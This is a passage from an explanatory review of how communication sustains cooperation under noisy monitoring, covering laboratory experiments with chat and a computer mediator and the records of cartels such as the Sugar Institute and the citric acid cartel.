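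Talk also made players in the laboratory more forgiving, whereas in most of the theorems reports make punishment possible. Under private monitoring, players who had cooperated and then got a bad signal cooperated again 43 percent of the time without chat, 59 percent with one chat and 73 percent with chat every round. Players who had defected and got a bad signal went back to cooperating 4 percent of the time without chat and 37 percent with chat every round.

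The return to cooperation bears on an old objection to joint punishments. Players who can talk may agree to call off a punishment that hurts them both, and if they expect to do so, the threat no longer deters them. Some theorists therefore predict that repeated talk can reduce cooperation. Dvorak and Fehrler found the opposite, although their game also has equilibria that avoid the problem because the punisher does not suffer.

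Without chat, cooperation was about equally low under all three kinds of monitoring. In theory, whether signals are public or private matters much more, but these players mostly failed to establish cooperation in the first place, so poor evidence could do little to reduce it.

### Do people notice what a comparison shows?

In Awaya and Krishna's examples, players can detect a defection only by comparing their signals. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, tested whether people can use this kind of evidence. They made both signals public, which stands in for truthful reporting by both players.

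The experiment had 144 participants, and the analysis covers 136 of them. Participants chatted for two minutes before each repeated prisoner's dilemma, which continued after each round with probability 0.8. Each signal was wrong 20 percent of the time. In one treatment, the two signals were always identical if the players chose the same action and independent if they did not, so a mismatch meant that exactly one player had defected. A lone defection produced a mismatch 68 percent of the time. In the other treatment, the signals were always independent.

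With the linked signals, players could sustain full cooperation by cooperating until the first mismatch, as long as the game continued with probability at least 0.54. With independent signals, the simplest comparable strategy required a probability of 0.81, slightly higher than the one in the experiment. Bao and colleagues therefore expected more cooperation with linked signals, but the cooperation rates were 78 percent with linked signals and 79 percent with independent ones.

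Participants' behavior depended on whether their signals were linked. With linked signals, an estimated 56 percent used a strategy that responded to mismatches, and most of these players stopped cooperating for good after the first one. Mismatches were common because some participants defected. With independent signals, an estimated 76 percent cooperated whatever they saw. After cooperating and seeing a bad signal about only their partner, players cooperated again 79 percent of the time with independent signals and 33 percent with linked ones.

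Uncertain evidence led people to punish each other less harshly, and the conversations beforehand may have encouraged this leniency. The independent treatment is a weak contrast because it was very close to the threshold at which cooperation becomes an equilibrium.

Since the signals were public, nobody had to decide whether to report one. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025), in *Exchanging Private Information to Sustain Cooperation in Noisy, Indefinitely Repeated Interactions*, registered a study of that decision that varies both the correlation of the signals and the opportunity to communicate. The study is designed to measure how the chance to report private information affects cooperation and how far it makes up for private monitoring, which would test the theory directly.

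### A computer as mediator

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested a mediator in a game that two players play only once, so there are no past actions to monitor. The mediator's advantage is again that it can keep the players' reports secret.

Two players had to divide 100 points. Each was strong or weak and knew only their own strength. If they failed to agree, they fought, and the total shrank to 70. Equally strong players got 35 each, while a strong player who fought a weak one took all 70. In the direct-talk treatment, the players sent each other a message about their strength and then made demands. In the mediated treatment, they sent their messages to a computer, which either recommended a division or did not mediate, in which case they fought. Either player could reject the recommendation.

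The computer followed the program that, in theory, produces the most peace, and the players knew the program. When half of the players were strong, it worked as follows:

- If both players said they were weak, it recommended 50 each.
- If one said strong and the other weak, it recommended 70 for the strong player and 30 for the weak one with probability 5/8, and otherwise 50 each.
- If both said they were strong, it recommended 50 each half of the time and refused to mediate the other half.

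The risk of a refusal keeps weak players from claiming to be strong. The recommendation of 50 each also hides the opponent's strength. If everyone is honest, a strong player who is offered 50 faces another strong player with probability 4/7 and a weak one with probability 3/7. Fighting is then worth 4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50, the same as accepting. If strong players accept, the outcome is peace 87.5 percent of the time.

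All 144 participants played several versions of the game, including one in which another participant acted as mediator without a fixed program.

| | Direct talk | Human mediator | Computer mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half are strong: weak players who admit it | 31% | 38% | 57% |
| Half are strong: peace | 57% | 50% | 55% |
| One third are strong: weak players who admit it | 30% | 49% | 64% |
| One third are strong: peace | 49% | 40% | 46% |

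As the theory predicts, weak players were much more honest with the computer than with each other. But peace was no more frequent with the computer, and it stayed far below the best possible rate of 87.5 percent, or 77.8 percent when one third of the players were strong.

Casella and colleagues trace the failure partly to that tie between accepting and fighting. Suppose that 43 percent of weak players claim to be strong, the share who did not admit their weakness to the computer when half the players were strong. A strong player who is offered 50 is now more likely to face a weak opponent, and by the same calculation fighting is worth about 51. In theory, strong players should then always reject, and the probability of peace drops sharply. In the experiment, honest strong players rejected more than a third of these offers. Accepting would have lowered their expected payoff by about one point,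 but each fight destroyed 30.

The same program also has many equilibria, with rates of peace from zero to the highest possible, and nothing guides the players to the most peaceful one. When one third of the players were strong, the best program did not hide the opponent's strength, and small lies could not cause such a sudden collapse. The computer still did no better than direct talk. Its program required it to refuse whenever both players said they were strong. It refused 228 times, partly because weak players lied, and would have refused 107 times if every weak player had been honest.

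Mediation did better in a simpler setting where only one player had private information. Casella and colleagues cite an experiment by Andreas Blume and co-authors in which a mediator made messages more truthful and raised payoffs moderately.

The results cast doubt on schemes that leave players exactly indifferent, as the best program for half-strong players does. A mediator can instead build in a margin. In the same game, a program that never hides the opponent's message gives strong players a clear reason to accept, but it should bring peace 80 percent of the time instead of 87.5 percent. In repeated games, the mediator's random tests can also give players strict incentives to be honest and obedient, though no experiment described here has tried such tests.

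### Cartels that kept records

Cartel members have more at stake than students in a laboratory, and they meet for years. Most cartels leave few records, but David Genesove and Wallace Mullin's *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (2001) uses detailed notes on the weekly meetings of the Sugar Institute, an association of American sugar refiners in the late 1920s and 1930s. The refiners did not fix prices or output directly. They agreed on uniform business practices, which made secret price cuts easier to spot, and used the meetings to interpret the agreement, adapt it, and decide whether someone had cheated. A refiner could also explain an action that might otherwise look like cheating. Some refiners did cheat, and the others retaliated only mildly.

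The refiners' meetings were more like the laboratory chats than the communication in the theorems, because the refiners had no fixed rule for responding to reports and argued about what the evidence meant.

The citric acid cartel of the early 1990s came closer to the theory of sales reports. Its members agreed on market shares and reported their sales to each other every month. Outside accountants audited the figures. A firm that had sold more than its share was expected to buy from one that had sold less, which worked as a transfer between them. In a 2011 paper, Harrington and Skrzypacz modeled agreements of this kind, including those in lysine and vitamins, and concluded that truthful sales reports were important to all the cartels they studied.

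The audits complicate the comparison because an audited report is partly verifiable and so is not cheap talk. The members paid for audits, which suggests that they did not rely only on the reporting scheme's incentives to keep everyone honest.

European cartels in organic peroxides and in heat stabilizers for plastics hired AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consulting firm, which the European Commission fined for its part in the cartels. The firm organized meetings, collected members' sales figures and supplied them with the resulting statistics. It took in reports as a mediator does, but the statistics it returned were closer to public talk than to the secret recommendations in Aoyagi's or Rahman's schemes.

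The firms in these cases took considerable trouble and legal risks to exchange information about sales, which would be hard to explain if the information were useless to them. The cases don't show how much the exchange raised profits. Researchers see only the cartels that authorities caught or that kept papers, and meetings, audits and consultants all leave evidence that can get a cartel caught. Firms that collude successfully without communicating leave no such evidence, and without an agreement they may not even be breaking the law. So the frequent communication in known cartels is weak evidence that colluding firms need to communicate.

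Researchers also cannot tell from the records which equilibrium the firms were playing, or whether they were playing one at all. As Dvorak and Fehrler point out, researchers usually cannot observe the noisy signals the firms saw, so they cannot check whether a report was honest or whether a punishment followed the evidence. For instance, the mild retaliation among the sugar refiners has several possible explanations. The refiners may have been forgiving because they knew the evidence was noisy, like the participants who kept talking. They may have had a harsher threat that they rarely needed to carry out, as in an equilibrium with long blocks. Or they may have found punishment too costly and put up with some cheating.
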